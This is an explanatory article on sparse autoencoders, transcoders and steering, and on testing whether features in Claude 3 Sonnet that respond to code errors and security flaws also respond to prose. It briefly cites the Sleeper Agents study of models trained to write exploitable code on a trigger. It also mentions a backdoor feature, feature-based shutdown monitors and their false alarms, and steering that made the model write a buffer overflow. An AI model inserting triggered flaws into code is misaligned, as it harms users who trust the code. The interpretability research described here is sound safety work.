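# Features in language models that respond to a concept in both code and prose

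## What a dictionary feature is and how to test whether it spans code and prose

A language model is a neural network that computes, at each point in a text, how likely every possible continuation is. Large models learn from source code and prose (natural-language text), including prose about software. Many concepts occur in both. For example, a security flaw can be a faulty line in a C program or the subject of a news article. Since 2024, researchers have reported components inside these models, called features, that respond to the same concept in both kinds of text. The best-known reports concern Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described features in that model that respond both to code with security flaws and to abstract discussion of such flaws.

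A feature that responds to security flaws in both code and prose would be some evidence that the model has one concept of a security flaw and applies it to both. But the feature might only detect a word such as "overflow", which appears in code comments as well as articles. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how researchers find features, and a fixed set of tests.

### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

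A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words and code. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Each layer reads the running vector at each token, called the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and in most language models it does so only from earlier tokens to later ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

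Neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP, are the obvious units to inspect, but many are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the common explanation, called superposition, that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. This is possible because a space with thousands of dimensions has far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions. On this view, the natural unit is a direction in the activations, and a neuron is an arbitrary mixture of such directions. The directions that researchers find do seem to differ from individual neurons. For 82% of the features in one Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found no neuron in any earlier layer whose activity correlated with the feature's at more than 0.3.

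### How a sparse autoencoder works

Dictionary learning describes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It has two halves. The encoder computes a strength for every feature:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

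Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector of $D$ activations at one token, and $i$ runs over the dictionary's $F$ features, where $F$ is much larger than $D$. The vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ holds the $D$ learned weights for feature $i$, and $b_i$ is a learned offset. The dot product multiplies each weight by the matching entry of $\mathbf{x}$ and adds up the results, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Feature $i$ "fires" at a token when $f_i$ is above zero.

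The decoder rebuilds the activation vector from these strengths:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{m}$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, again with $D$ numbers, $\mathbf{m}$ is a learned constant vector, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the following loss small:

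$$\text{loss} = \text{mean}\left[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\left(f_1\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + \dots + f_F\|\mathbf{d}_F\|\right)\right]$$

The mean is over many tokens, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. The squared length of $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction error. The sum in round brackets is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the firing features. Researchers choose $\lambda$ to set the balance between the error and the penalty. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise shrink every strength and lengthen every direction to match, which would nearly eliminate the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

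A simple case shows why this produces few firing features. Suppose all directions have length one and are perpendicular, and $\mathbf{x}$ contains an amount $c$ of one of them. The best strength $f$ for that feature minimises $(c-f)^2+\lambda f$, which gives $f = c-\lambda/2$ if $c$ is larger than $\lambda/2$, and zero otherwise. The penalty $\lambda f$ therefore slightly reduces large contributions and removes small ones.

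Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired at a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The dictionaries don't capture the rest, so failing to find a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a common alternative, TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest strengths at each token.

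Peng and colleagues also distinguish a feature, which is a number that the SAE computes, from a concept, which is a quality that a text has or lacks. The training loss contains no term for meaning, so people or other language models label a feature afterwards, with a phrase such as "security flaw", by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly. The label is a hypothesis about how the feature behaves on other texts, and it is a rather ambitious one when the feature is supposed to cover both code and prose. Training adds a complication because it can split a broad feature into narrower ones or let a narrow feature absorb part of a broad one's range.

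### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes a model's state at one place but doesn't show how one feature leads to another. A transcoder helps with this. It has a similar encoder and decoder, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, as Yang, Xiong and colleagues explain in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026). Its features therefore bridge the part of the layer that is hardest to follow mathematically. An explicit error term keeps track of what the transcoder fails to predict. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature computed at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) justifies the extra complexity on practical grounds, since separate transcoders tend to repeat nearly the same feature at successive layers, which makes the analysis harder to follow.

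From transcoder features researchers build an attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt of which features contributed to which others and to the output. Its nodes are the input tokens, the firing features, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\rightarrow t} = a_s\,w_{s\rightarrow t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source on this prompt and $w_{s\rightarrow t}$ is the connection between the two, meaning how much the input to $t$ changes for each unit of $s$. A source with strength 4 and connection 0.5 contributes 2 to the target; one with strength 3 and connection −0.2 takes away 0.6. The incoming edges add up to the target's total input, and the target fires if this total passes its threshold. The addition is exact only because researchers freeze the attention patterns at the values they had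 on that prompt. The graph can therefore show what information attention carried from one token to another, but not why attention carried it.

A graph can help test whether a feature spans code and prose because it shows how the model uses the feature. If the same feature links a flawed line of C to the model's warning about it, and also links an English description of the flaw to the model's reply, that is much stronger evidence of a shared concept than the feature firing on both. However, the transcoders only approximate the model. When the best cross-layer transcoder replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer test model, the model gave its original next token on about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore check their graphs by changing features in the real model and observing the effects. They also group features with similar roles into single boxes by hand, such as three features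 that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. A box labelled "security flaw" in a graph for code could therefore contain entirely different features from a box with the same label in a graph for prose.

### Steering and probes

Steering means setting a feature's strength, or adding its direction to the activations, to see how the output changes. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, slightly simplified, the update is

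$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + (v - z_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the residual stream at a token, $z_i$ the current strength of feature $i$, $v$ the value the researcher wants and $\mathbf{d}_i$ the feature's direction. Setting $v$ to zero removes the feature, and a large $v$ forces it on. In the most famous demonstration, Templeton and colleagues set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest natural strength, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

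Ten times the natural maximum is far outside what the model normally computes, so an experiment like this shows that the direction can produce an effect but is weaker evidence that the model relies on it in ordinary text. A more direct check is to remove a feature where it fires without intervention. How strongly a feature fires is a poor guide to how much its removal changes the output. On a question about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, Templeton and colleagues found that only three of the ten most strongly firing features were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most.

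A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations with labelled examples, such as functions with and without a flaw. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the activations directly. Dictionaries are still useful for the present question, mainly because a probe starts from the researcher's own categories. If a researcher gives flawed functions and sentences about flaws the same label and trains a probe on the mixture, the probe may well find a direction that covers both, whether or not the model represents them as one concept. An SAE is trained without labels, so any feature that responds to both code and prose comes from the activations and the dictionary's training. A probe trained only on code that also works on prose would be fair evidence too.

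Neither a successful probe nor a feature that fires on a concept shows that the model uses that information in its output. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, compared vulnerable C and C++ functions with their repaired versions. On pairs of matched length, a linear probe gave the vulnerable function the higher score in 78% of cases, against 64% for a baseline that only counted code tokens. The models' written verdicts on such pairs were near chance for three of the six models and at 55% to 57% for the rest. Evidently, information can be easy to read from the activations and still have little effect on the output.

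### Four steps of breadth and three tests

The breadth of a feature is how far from the original code it still fires. Four steps cover the cases in the literature:

1. Other programming languages.
2. Prose about software, such as a bug report or a security advisory.
3. Prose about anything else. For a security flaw this might be a sentence about a lock that opens with any key.
4. Images.

A feature can fail even the shortest step, from one programming language to another. Templeton and colleagues found that Python features carried over somewhat to Java, a related language, but not to the more distant Haskell. Some of their features also fired on relevant images, even though the dictionary was trained only on text. The steps are therefore only roughly ordered by distance, and a feature may well pass a later one but fail an earlier one.

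At each step, the feature should pass three tests. It should activate when the concept is present, stay inactive when the concept is absent, and have the matching effect when steered.

The presence test gets the least attention, because researchers usually label a feature by looking only at texts on which it fires. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to the ones that activate a feature, then counted how many of the new texts activated it too. In a dictionary with about a million features for the small model Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they examined had very clear labels. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters judged most of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals. On average, features in wider dictionaries fired on a smaller share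 of the new texts. If a feature misses 40% of flawed C functions, its failure to fire on a few English sentences is weak evidence that it is "only" a code feature, so a researcher should measure the miss rate in code first.

The most worrying evidence on the absence test concerns a different concept, reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected features that fired more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into text with no reasoning in it. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the supposed reasoning features fired. None of the remaining features they analysed passed every check either, because a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning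 that did not.

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this, based on the $\lambda/2$ threshold above. Suppose reasoning adds one fixed direction for a recurring word like "wait", plus a varied remainder that spreads over $k-1$ other directions. The more directions the remainder covers, the smaller its share in each, and the more of these shares fall below the threshold. The amount of the remainder that the SAE is expected to keep shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows, while the direction for the recurring word is kept. They present the model as motivation, not as a description of real SAE training. Still, security flaws seem to fit it uncomfortably well, because they take many forms while a few words, such as "exploit" or the name of a notorious C function, recur around them.

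A steering test should use the kind of text that the claim is about. If raising a feature makes a model write flawed C, that is evidence about code. For evidence about prose, raising the feature should also make the model mention flaws while writing English, and removing it should make the model overlook a flaw that an English prompt describes.

### Four short inputs

A small example makes the tests concrete. This C function copies a name into an array of sixteen bytes and prints it. The function `strcpy` copies until the name ends, so a long name overruns the array, a flaw known as a buffer overflow:

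```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char line[16];
    strcpy(line, name);
    puts(line);
}
```

The repaired version tells the copying function how much room there is:

```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char line[16];
    snprintf(line, sizeof line, "%s", name);
    puts(line);
}
```

An English sentence can describe the flaw: "The function copies a name of any length into sixteen bytes, so a long name overwrites the memory next to them." Another can describe the same function without mentioning the flaw: "The function keeps a copy of a name in memory and prints it on a line of its own."

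| Flawed code | Repaired code | Sentence on the flaw | Neutral sentence | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fires | silent | fires | silent | Candidate cross-domain feature for the flaw |
| fires | silent | silent | silent | The flaw in code only, or just the token `strcpy` |
| silent | silent | fires | silent | Talk about flaws |
| fires | fires | silent | silent | C code, or string handling in C |
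| fires | fires | fires | silent | Memory safety as a topic, whether or not anything is wrong |
| fires | fires | fires | fires | Programs that copy or print text |
| silent | silent | fires | fires | Prose about software |

The top row shows the pattern that a cross-domain feature for the flaw should produce, but four inputs cannot establish that the feature is one. It might respond to `strcpy` in the code and "overwrites" in the sentence, rather than to anything they share. Further inputs can separate these explanations: an overflow caused by a loop that runs one step too far, with no `strcpy`; a safe function that checks the length before it calls `strcpy`; and a sentence that denies the flaw ("a long name cannot overwrite anything here"). The denial is harder to interpret because code contains a flaw, while a sentence only mentions one. A feature that also fires on the denial is tracking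 the topic of overflows, not the judgement that one exists.

The row in which the feature activates on both functions and the flaw sentence calls for particular caution, because models' judgements follow a similar pattern. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models on vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. Of these, 64 gave both versions the same verdict more often than they would have if the two answers were independent, and the researchers conclude that the text shared by both versions determines the verdict. Without the repaired function, the test could not distinguish a feature for "code that handles memory" from a feature for "code with a memory flaw".

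Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations for the two functions are identical up to the copying call, where the texts diverge. A feature therefore fires equally on `char line[16]` in both, and averaging over the whole function dilutes any difference that appears from the call onward. Results also depend on whether a function is compared with its own repair or judged alone. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, studied eight models on paired C code and took the average difference between vulnerable and repaired functions as a direction. In 87% to 88% of pairs, the vulnerable function lay further along this direction than its own repair. But probes that classified single functions as vulnerable or safe reached an AUROC of only 0.648, where AUROC is the chance that a random vulnerable function scores above a random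 safe one and 0.5 is guessing. Probes that told one kind of flaw from another had a median of 0.877. A feature could therefore fire more strongly on most vulnerable functions, including `greet`, than on their repairs and still be a bad detector of flawed code in general. A claim that a feature "fires on vulnerable code" should come with both the paired result and the single-function result.

### Natural language inside source files

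Code often contains prose, though the example so far has treated the two as separate. *NatGen* (2022) distinguishes two channels in source code: a formal one that compilers and interpreters use, and a natural one that people use, which includes variable names and comments. Error messages also belong to the natural channel. A function with the comment "TODO: this can overflow" contains an English description of its own flaw. If a feature fires on that comment and on an article about security, it may be responding to English in both places.

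Models rely heavily on the names in code. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in programs without changing what the programs did. GPT-4o's score for summarising whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7. It recognised a Minesweeper game when the original names were present, but described updates to a grid line by line when they were replaced. First-attempt accuracy at predicting a program's output also fell, from 85.7% to 76.1% on one benchmark and from 85.4% to 71.2% on another, even though names should not matter for that task. But summaries of competition-style programs, which tend to have one-letter names and familiar algorithms, barely got worse.

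Misleading names are more informative than missing ones, because they conflict with what the code does. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, gave programs the names from unrelated programs and found that models' answers often drifted towards the meaning of the borrowed names. They tested models such as GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3 70B, which are old by now, but so are many of the models in which researchers have studied features. Names can also mislead models about security. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2023), renaming a variable to "buffer" led a model to report a buffer overflow that did not exist, and giving a function a name like "non vulnerable" made models more likely to judge the code safe.

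In *Inside Out*, Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed (2025) trained probes on three models of the Qwen family and could tell from the activations whether Java code contained comments and, to some extent, which type. Adding or removing this "comment" direction changed performance on coding tasks by between −90% and +67%. So models represent the presence of English in code, and a feature that fires on both commented code and prose might be tracking only that, rather than flaws.

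Juliet, a widely used collection of small flawed programs, can make this problem worse because it often names its functions "good" and "bad". To build training data from Juliet for a model that finds vulnerabilities, *VulnLLM-R* (2025) removed all comments from the C and C++ programs, replaced the telltale function names with random ones, and deleted giveaway words from variable names and printed messages. A test of whether a feature spans code and prose needs at least this much cleaning of the code. The prose needs some cleaning too, because a sentence that mentions `strcpy` contains the name of a C function.

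Code stripped of meaningful names is unusual, and a feature may stop activating on it because the model can no longer identify what the program does. A more informative test is to use names that contradict what the code does. In the example above, a researcher could rename the repaired function `overflow_bug` and the flawed one `safe_copy`. A feature for the flaw should still activate on the function that overruns its array, while a feature for words about flaws should activate on the repaired function instead.

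## A code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues tested one Claude 3 Sonnet feature on short programs with a bug and English text with a related fault, much like the four inputs in the `greet` example. The feature fires on many kinds of program error in several programming languages. It is unclear whether it also fires on English descriptions of program errors, because they report no systematic test of that.

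### The model and its three dictionaries

Anthropic published the study in May 2024, and it has been on arXiv since May 2026. Version 3.0 of Claude 3 Sonnet was the company's mid-sized commercial model in May 2024 and is now several generations old. Before the study, it was unclear whether dictionary learning would work on a large model. The team's previous paper had used a one-layer model.

The code error feature is called 1M/1013764, where 1M refers to its dictionary and 1013764 is its number. That dictionary is the smallest of the three, with about a million features. About 2% of its features were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 35% in the middle dictionary and 65% in the largest.

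The team chose the residual stream at the middle layer because it was smaller than the MLP layer and so required less computation, and because they thought it especially likely to contain abstract features. The training data resembled parts of the model's own training text, but included none of the user-assistant dialogues on which Anthropic fine-tunes its models.

### From a misspelt variable to many kinds of error

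Templeton and colleagues searched for features in programming text because it allows precise statements about whether something is correct. They began with a Python function that should add two numbers but misspells one of them:

```python
def add(left, right):
    return left + rihgt
```

Python accepts this definition, but calling the function raises an error because `rihgt` doesn't exist. The feature started firing at the misspelt name and continued almost without a break, although the prompt contained no error message.

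The feature also fired on the same mistake in C and in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp that writes the sum as `(+ left rihgt)`, so it is not specific to Python. It did not fire on typos in English text, including a request to simplify some directions that contained the words "turn rihgt", so it is not a general detector of spelling mistakes. It did fire on `1 / 0` and on a function call with invalid input, neither of which contains a typo, so it responds to more than typos in code.

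In the invalid input example, the function `repeat(message, n)` prints a message `n` times, and the call sets `n` to −1. This makes no sense to a programmer, but Python runs it without an error. The loop executes zero times and the function prints nothing. The feature still fired, which suggests that it tracks mistakes rather than crashes. However, this is only one example, and the model may have wrongly expected a crash.

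The team also looked through texts from their dataset on which the feature fires. They found seven kinds of error:

- array overflow
- assertion of something provably false, such as `1==2`
- a string passed to a function that expects an integer
- division by zero
- addition of a string to an integer
- writing to a null pointer
- exit with a nonzero error code

Exiting with a nonzero code isn't a bug in itself, since programs normally do this to report that something went wrong. The team concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, but they did not claim that it covers all of them. They suspected that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

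These tests are fairly convincing together because each rules out a simpler explanation that the previous ones left open. But they use only a handful of prompts, and the list of seven comes from texts on which the feature fired, so they don't show how many errors the feature misses. Templeton and colleagues report difficulty measuring this for any feature, mainly because it is hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way. Later measurements by Tian and colleagues show that a plausible label can be very misleading about this. Eight of the features they examined had labels that scored above 0.9 for clarity, but these features did not fire on any of the new texts written to match their labels. For three of the eight, the problem may have been the new texts, which opened immediately with the words meant to activate the feature.

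The team also describes no test of the feature on a correct program, so the code inputs lacked a proper control. The text before `rihgt` partly substitutes for one, because the feature began to fire only at the error. Testing a correct version of each program, like the repaired `greet`, would have shown whether the feature also fires on unusual but harmless code.

### Typos in English and errors described in English

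In the "turn rihgt" test, the same misspelt word occurs in the code and in the directions, but the feature fires only in the code. This rules out both the word's letters and misspelling in general as explanations for why it fires there.

But it is very weak evidence on whether the feature spans code and prose, because the concept and the kind of text both change. In the Python function, `rihgt` is a program error because it refers to nothing and the function cannot run. In the directions, it is a typo that most readers would easily correct. A feature for program errors should not activate on that typo, however it responds to prose about program errors.

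One could test whether the code error feature responds to prose by comparing its activation on a sentence such as "The function adds its first argument to a variable that nobody has defined, so every call fails" with its activation on a sentence that describes the working function. Templeton and colleagues say that features often respond to both concrete examples and abstract discussion of a concept, but their example is the unsafe code feature. They also mention that the unsafe code feature and a backdoor feature fire on certain images, but report nothing similar for the code error feature.

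The prompts also differed in format, which is a smaller complication. The request about directions was a dialogue between a user and an assistant, a format missing from the dictionary's training data, whereas the Python prompts were plain terminal sessions. This difference probably doesn't explain why the feature failed to fire on the request, because other features from the same dictionary did fire in dialogues. Testing the feature on a typo in plain prose and a bug in a dialogue would have settled the question.

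### Errors in chat logs and forum posts

The published examples that activate the feature most strongly contain some conversation. Templeton and colleagues took them from The Pile and Common Crawl, two standard research datasets, and printed eight short excerpts. Most are code or terminal sessions, but three appear to come from chats or forums:

- In a chat log, a user types out a script one line at a time, including `exit 1`.
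- A line of code that writes to memory address zero runs straight into an English sentence of explanation.
- Someone signs off with thanks, a heart and `REPEAT UNTIL 0==1`, a loop that can never end. A question from the forum Hacker News about colleges follows.

All three examples contain a line of faulty or deliberately absurd code. They show that the feature can fire on code in the middle of a conversation, but not whether it fires on a description of an error that includes no code.

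The remaining five excerpts have the naming problem described in the previous section. Three contain the names `thisFunctionCrashes`, `notAValidPythonModule` and `hahahaICrash`. Another connects to a web address that begins with "wrong.host", and the fifth runs a file whose name begins with "macro-error". Most of these programs appear to be tests or demonstrations that are meant to fail. English words can't fully explain the feature's activity, because it also responds to `1 / 0`, which contains none. But they may well make the activity stronger, which would help explain why these texts rank so high.

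A researcher could measure the name's effect by giving `thisFunctionCrashes` a neutral name and comparing how strongly the feature activates before and after. A large drop would weaken the evidence that the feature tracks what code does. It would also be the first evidence that the feature responds to English about errors, at least inside a name.

### Raising and lowering the feature

Templeton and colleagues also steered the feature by setting its strength at every token to a chosen multiple of its highest value on the training data. The encoder never produces a negative strength, but a researcher can set one to subtract the feature's direction from the activations.

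Researchers usually had to set a feature to values outside its natural range to get interesting effects. The team suspects this is because they changed one feature at a time, while in ordinary text several related features would fire together. Extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, typically made the model produce nonsense.

They ran three experiments with the code error feature, all in a Python terminal session that defines `add` and then calls `add(1, 2)`:

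1. With a correct function and the feature at three times its maximum, the model wrote an error message. It stated that Python's `+` does not support two integers, which is false, and located the fault in a file on somebody's computer, although the session involved no file.
2. With the misspelt function, the model normally predicted the right error, that the name `rihgt` is not defined. With the feature at minus five times its maximum, it gave the answer 3, as if the bug were absent.
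3. The team then added `>>>`, the marker with which Python asks for a new line of code, to the end of the second prompt. With the feature again at minus five times its maximum, the model rewrote the function with `right` spelt correctly.

Templeton and colleagues describe the third result as sensitive to the details of the prompt, but take it as a sign of a deep connection between the feature and the model's understanding of bugs. It is also the strongest evidence of what the feature represents, because the first two results fit a much narrower reading, in which the feature means that an error message is about to appear. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes features of roughly this type. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words associated with reputation. The text that activates it has no simple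 description, except that such words are likely to come next.

A feature for upcoming error messages would fire on most of the erroneous programs above but not on the directions, where no error message would follow. Raising it would produce a message and lowering it would suppress one. But lowering it should not make the model correct the spelling of a variable, and in the third experiment it did. This result is the best evidence for the more abstract reading, though also the most fragile. Both readings may be partly right, since recognising a bug is a good way to predict an error message.

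The team compared feature steering with a simpler method, in which they averaged the activations on one or two examples of a concept, subtracted the average for counterexamples, and steered with the difference. The simpler method was about as effective for two of the seven concepts for which feature steering had worked. For the other five, including code errors, only the feature produced useful changes. This is some evidence that the code error feature captures more than the contrast between one buggy snippet and one correct one. But the team adjusted the steering strengths by hand, and they expect the simpler method might do as well with more examples.

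None of the three published experiments directly tests the feature on prose, and none covers C or Scheme. An error message contains English words, but it follows the Python interpreter's fixed format. To test steering on prose, researchers could describe a working program in English, increase the feature's activation and ask the model whether the program has a bug.

### Python, Java and Haskell

Most of the code features that Templeton and colleagues describe are much less general. Some fire on particular elements of syntax, and when the team coloured a program by which of these features fired, the result looked like the syntax highlighting in a code editor. The team chose these features mainly because they fire on Python, and the features carried over somewhat to Java but not to Haskell.

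The team hypothesized that more abstract features are more likely to span many programming languages, but said they had found only one concrete example, the code error feature. The contrast still offers some support for the hypothesis. Scheme looks about as different from Python as Haskell does, so the code error feature can't depend on the punctuation that Python and Java share.

The team picked the syntax features for their behaviour on Python, and a search that started from several languages might have found syntax features that cover all of them. The tests in Python, C and Scheme also reused the same names, so `rihgt` always appeared shortly after a correctly spelt `right`. A feature that responded to this mismatch in anything resembling code would have passed all three. The feature also responds to other kinds of error, such as division by zero, which makes that explanation unlikely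 for the feature as a whole, but these examples don't provide a matched comparison across languages. A better test would put each kind of error into each language, with different names every time.

### The dispute over weak activations

The label "code error" is based mostly on texts that activate the feature strongly. Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objected that the feature "fires on many things that aren't code error". A safety system that shut down a model whenever the feature fired would therefore raise too many false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss real errors.

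Aizi's detailed argument is about the Golden Gate Bridge feature and gives no figures for this one. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activations per feature for the bridge feature and three others, from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Texts that strongly activated a feature fitted its label well. But Aizi estimated from the published chart that fewer than 10% of the bridge feature's activations were strong enough to be about the bridge, and that the median activation was irrelevant to it. The code error feature was not one of the four, which the team had chosen for their straightforward meanings, so how often it activates on irrelevant text is unknown.

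The way the team sampled examples makes the problem harder to see. They divided the span from zero to the maximum activation into ranges of equal width and sampled texts from each. If most activations are weak, this sampling makes weak activations look much rarer than they are. Aizi suggested printing the share of activations that falls in each range.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that features are less specific when they activate weakly, and gave several possible reasons. A weak activation might reflect low confidence that the concept is present, or it might mark a related idea, such as another San Francisco landmark in the case of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. It might also come from imperfect dictionary training, interference between feature directions that aren't quite perpendicular, or a slightly wrong label. They were not very worried, because the strongest activations affect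 the model's behaviour most. They also found that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without increasing reconstruction error much.

Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, was less reassured by the charts and described features as "leaky" because they fire on irrelevant text and fire unexpectedly weakly on relevant text. To Burget, only activations above roughly 0.3 to 0.4 on the chart's scale seemed trustworthy, and those are a small fraction of the total. Joseph Bloom replied that weak activations may contribute little to the reconstruction, and that the information inside the model may itself be messy. Bloom suggested thoroughly studying the effects of removing weak activations.

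A commenter on Aizi's post agreed that the strongest examples shouldn't define a feature, but proposed weighting each activation by its strength. For example, if a feature fires on 900 harmless tokens at strength 0.5 and on 100 errors at strength 8, only 10% of its activations are on errors, but errors account for 800 of the 1,250 units of total strength, or 64%. The unweighted figure matters for an alarm that goes off at any activation, but the weighted figure is a better guide to what the feature mostly contributes to the model's later computation.

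The same commenter also warned that if the weak activations serve other purposes, removing the feature would damage other abilities, and the weak activations of several other features might jointly represent an error. As evidence against this, the commenter cited the experiment in which the model ignored the bug, and described it as removing the feature. But the team set the feature to minus five times its maximum instead of zero, which pushes the activations in a direction that the feature never pushes them in ordinary text. This could override information about the bug that other features carry, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would still detect the bug if the feature were absent.

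The code error feature may activate weakly on English accounts of crashes, but its weak activations could also be unrelated noise. A list of top examples would not show which. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one feature's strongest activations concern nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones seem to concern international conflict more broadly. Sampling weaker activations helps only partly. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on top examples miss much of what a feature responds to, while labels based on examples from all levels of strength can be too broad to be meaningful.

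A single weak response to an English sentence about a bug would therefore be poor evidence of whether the feature detects bugs described in prose. A researcher could find the response strength that best separates faulty programs from correct ones, then compare how often the feature exceeds it on English descriptions of bugs and on descriptions of working programs.

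## A security vulnerability feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Feature 1M/570621, which Templeton and colleagues call the unsafe code feature, comes from the same dictionary as the code error feature. For this one, they do report a response to prose. It fires on code with security vulnerabilities, on abstract discussion of vulnerabilities and on certain images. They published fewer tests of it than of the code error feature.

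### A search that used only code

The team usually searched for features by giving the model a few prompts and looking at which features fired. For unsafe code they used a small dataset of secure and vulnerable programs instead. They adapted it from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), a study that trained models to write exploitable code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then fitted a linear classifier, which gives each program a score:

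$$s = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_F f_F + c$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the program. Fitting adjusts the weights $w_i$ and the constant $c$ until vulnerable programs tend to score high and secure ones low. A feature with a large positive weight helps separate the two groups, so it is a candidate for a vulnerability feature.

The classifier's labels concerned only code, so fitting it didn't favour features that also respond to prose. This feature's response to prose is therefore more interesting than if the team had searched with programs and articles together. But a classifier can give weight to many features, and the team doesn't say how many candidates it examined or why it chose this one. If it chose the candidate that responded to the widest range of inputs, that range is less surprising.

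The team also doesn't give the size of the dataset or the classifier's accuracy. With about a million features, one could match the labels by luck. Suppose there were 20 programs, half of them vulnerable, and each feature fired on each program at random. The chance that a given feature sorted all 20 correctly would be at most 1 in $2^{20}$, and the dictionary has exactly $2^{20}$ features, so we would expect at most about one to succeed. With 40 programs, the chance of any feature succeeding by luck would be negligible. A systematic difference between the groups is a more serious problem. If one group had longer programs or a certain style of comment, a feature for that difference could separate the groups, however many programs there were.

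### Discussion, images and the word "vulnerability"

The images that activate the feature show people bypassing security measures, which is striking because the dictionary was trained only on text. However, the team picked the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. It also found that some features activate strongly on many images regardless of content. Testing unrelated images is therefore an important control, but the team reports no such test for this feature.

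If the image result is reliable, the label "unsafe code" is probably too narrow. A vulnerable program has a weakness in its defences, and a person who bypasses a security measure exploits such a weakness. A feature that responds to both might represent something like "protection that fails". One could test this with the third step of breadth, for example with a sentence about a lock that opens with any key, but the team describes no such test.

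The appendix lists other security features. The dictionary that contains 1M/570621 also has a feature for the word "vulnerability" in security contexts (1M/598678) and another for descriptions of phishing or spoofing (1M/947328). The largest dictionary has one for discussion of backdoors in code (34M/1385669). These labels are short, and Claude wrote most of them, so they describe the features only roughly.

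The dictionary has a separate feature for the word "vulnerability". The sparsity penalty discourages using two features for one word, so 1M/570621 probably does more than detect that word. It could still depend on related words such as "exploit" or "attacker". A researcher could check by testing it on a flaw described in everyday language, like the sentence about the sixteen-byte array in the `greet` example. The list also shows that security prose is spread over several features, so even if 1M/570621 spans code and prose, it may carry only part of what the model represents about vulnerabilities.

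### Steering the model towards a memory bug

Templeton and colleagues set the feature to five times its highest natural strength while the model completed a small C program that copies a greeting and prints it. Normally the model reserved enough memory for the copy and released it afterwards. With the feature raised, it reserved one byte too few, causing a buffer overflow, and never released the memory.

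Both versions copy the text with `strcpy`. The steered model introduced the flaw by changing the amount of memory allocated, which determines whether the copy is safe. This is decent evidence that the feature concerns more than the names that tend to appear in vulnerable code.

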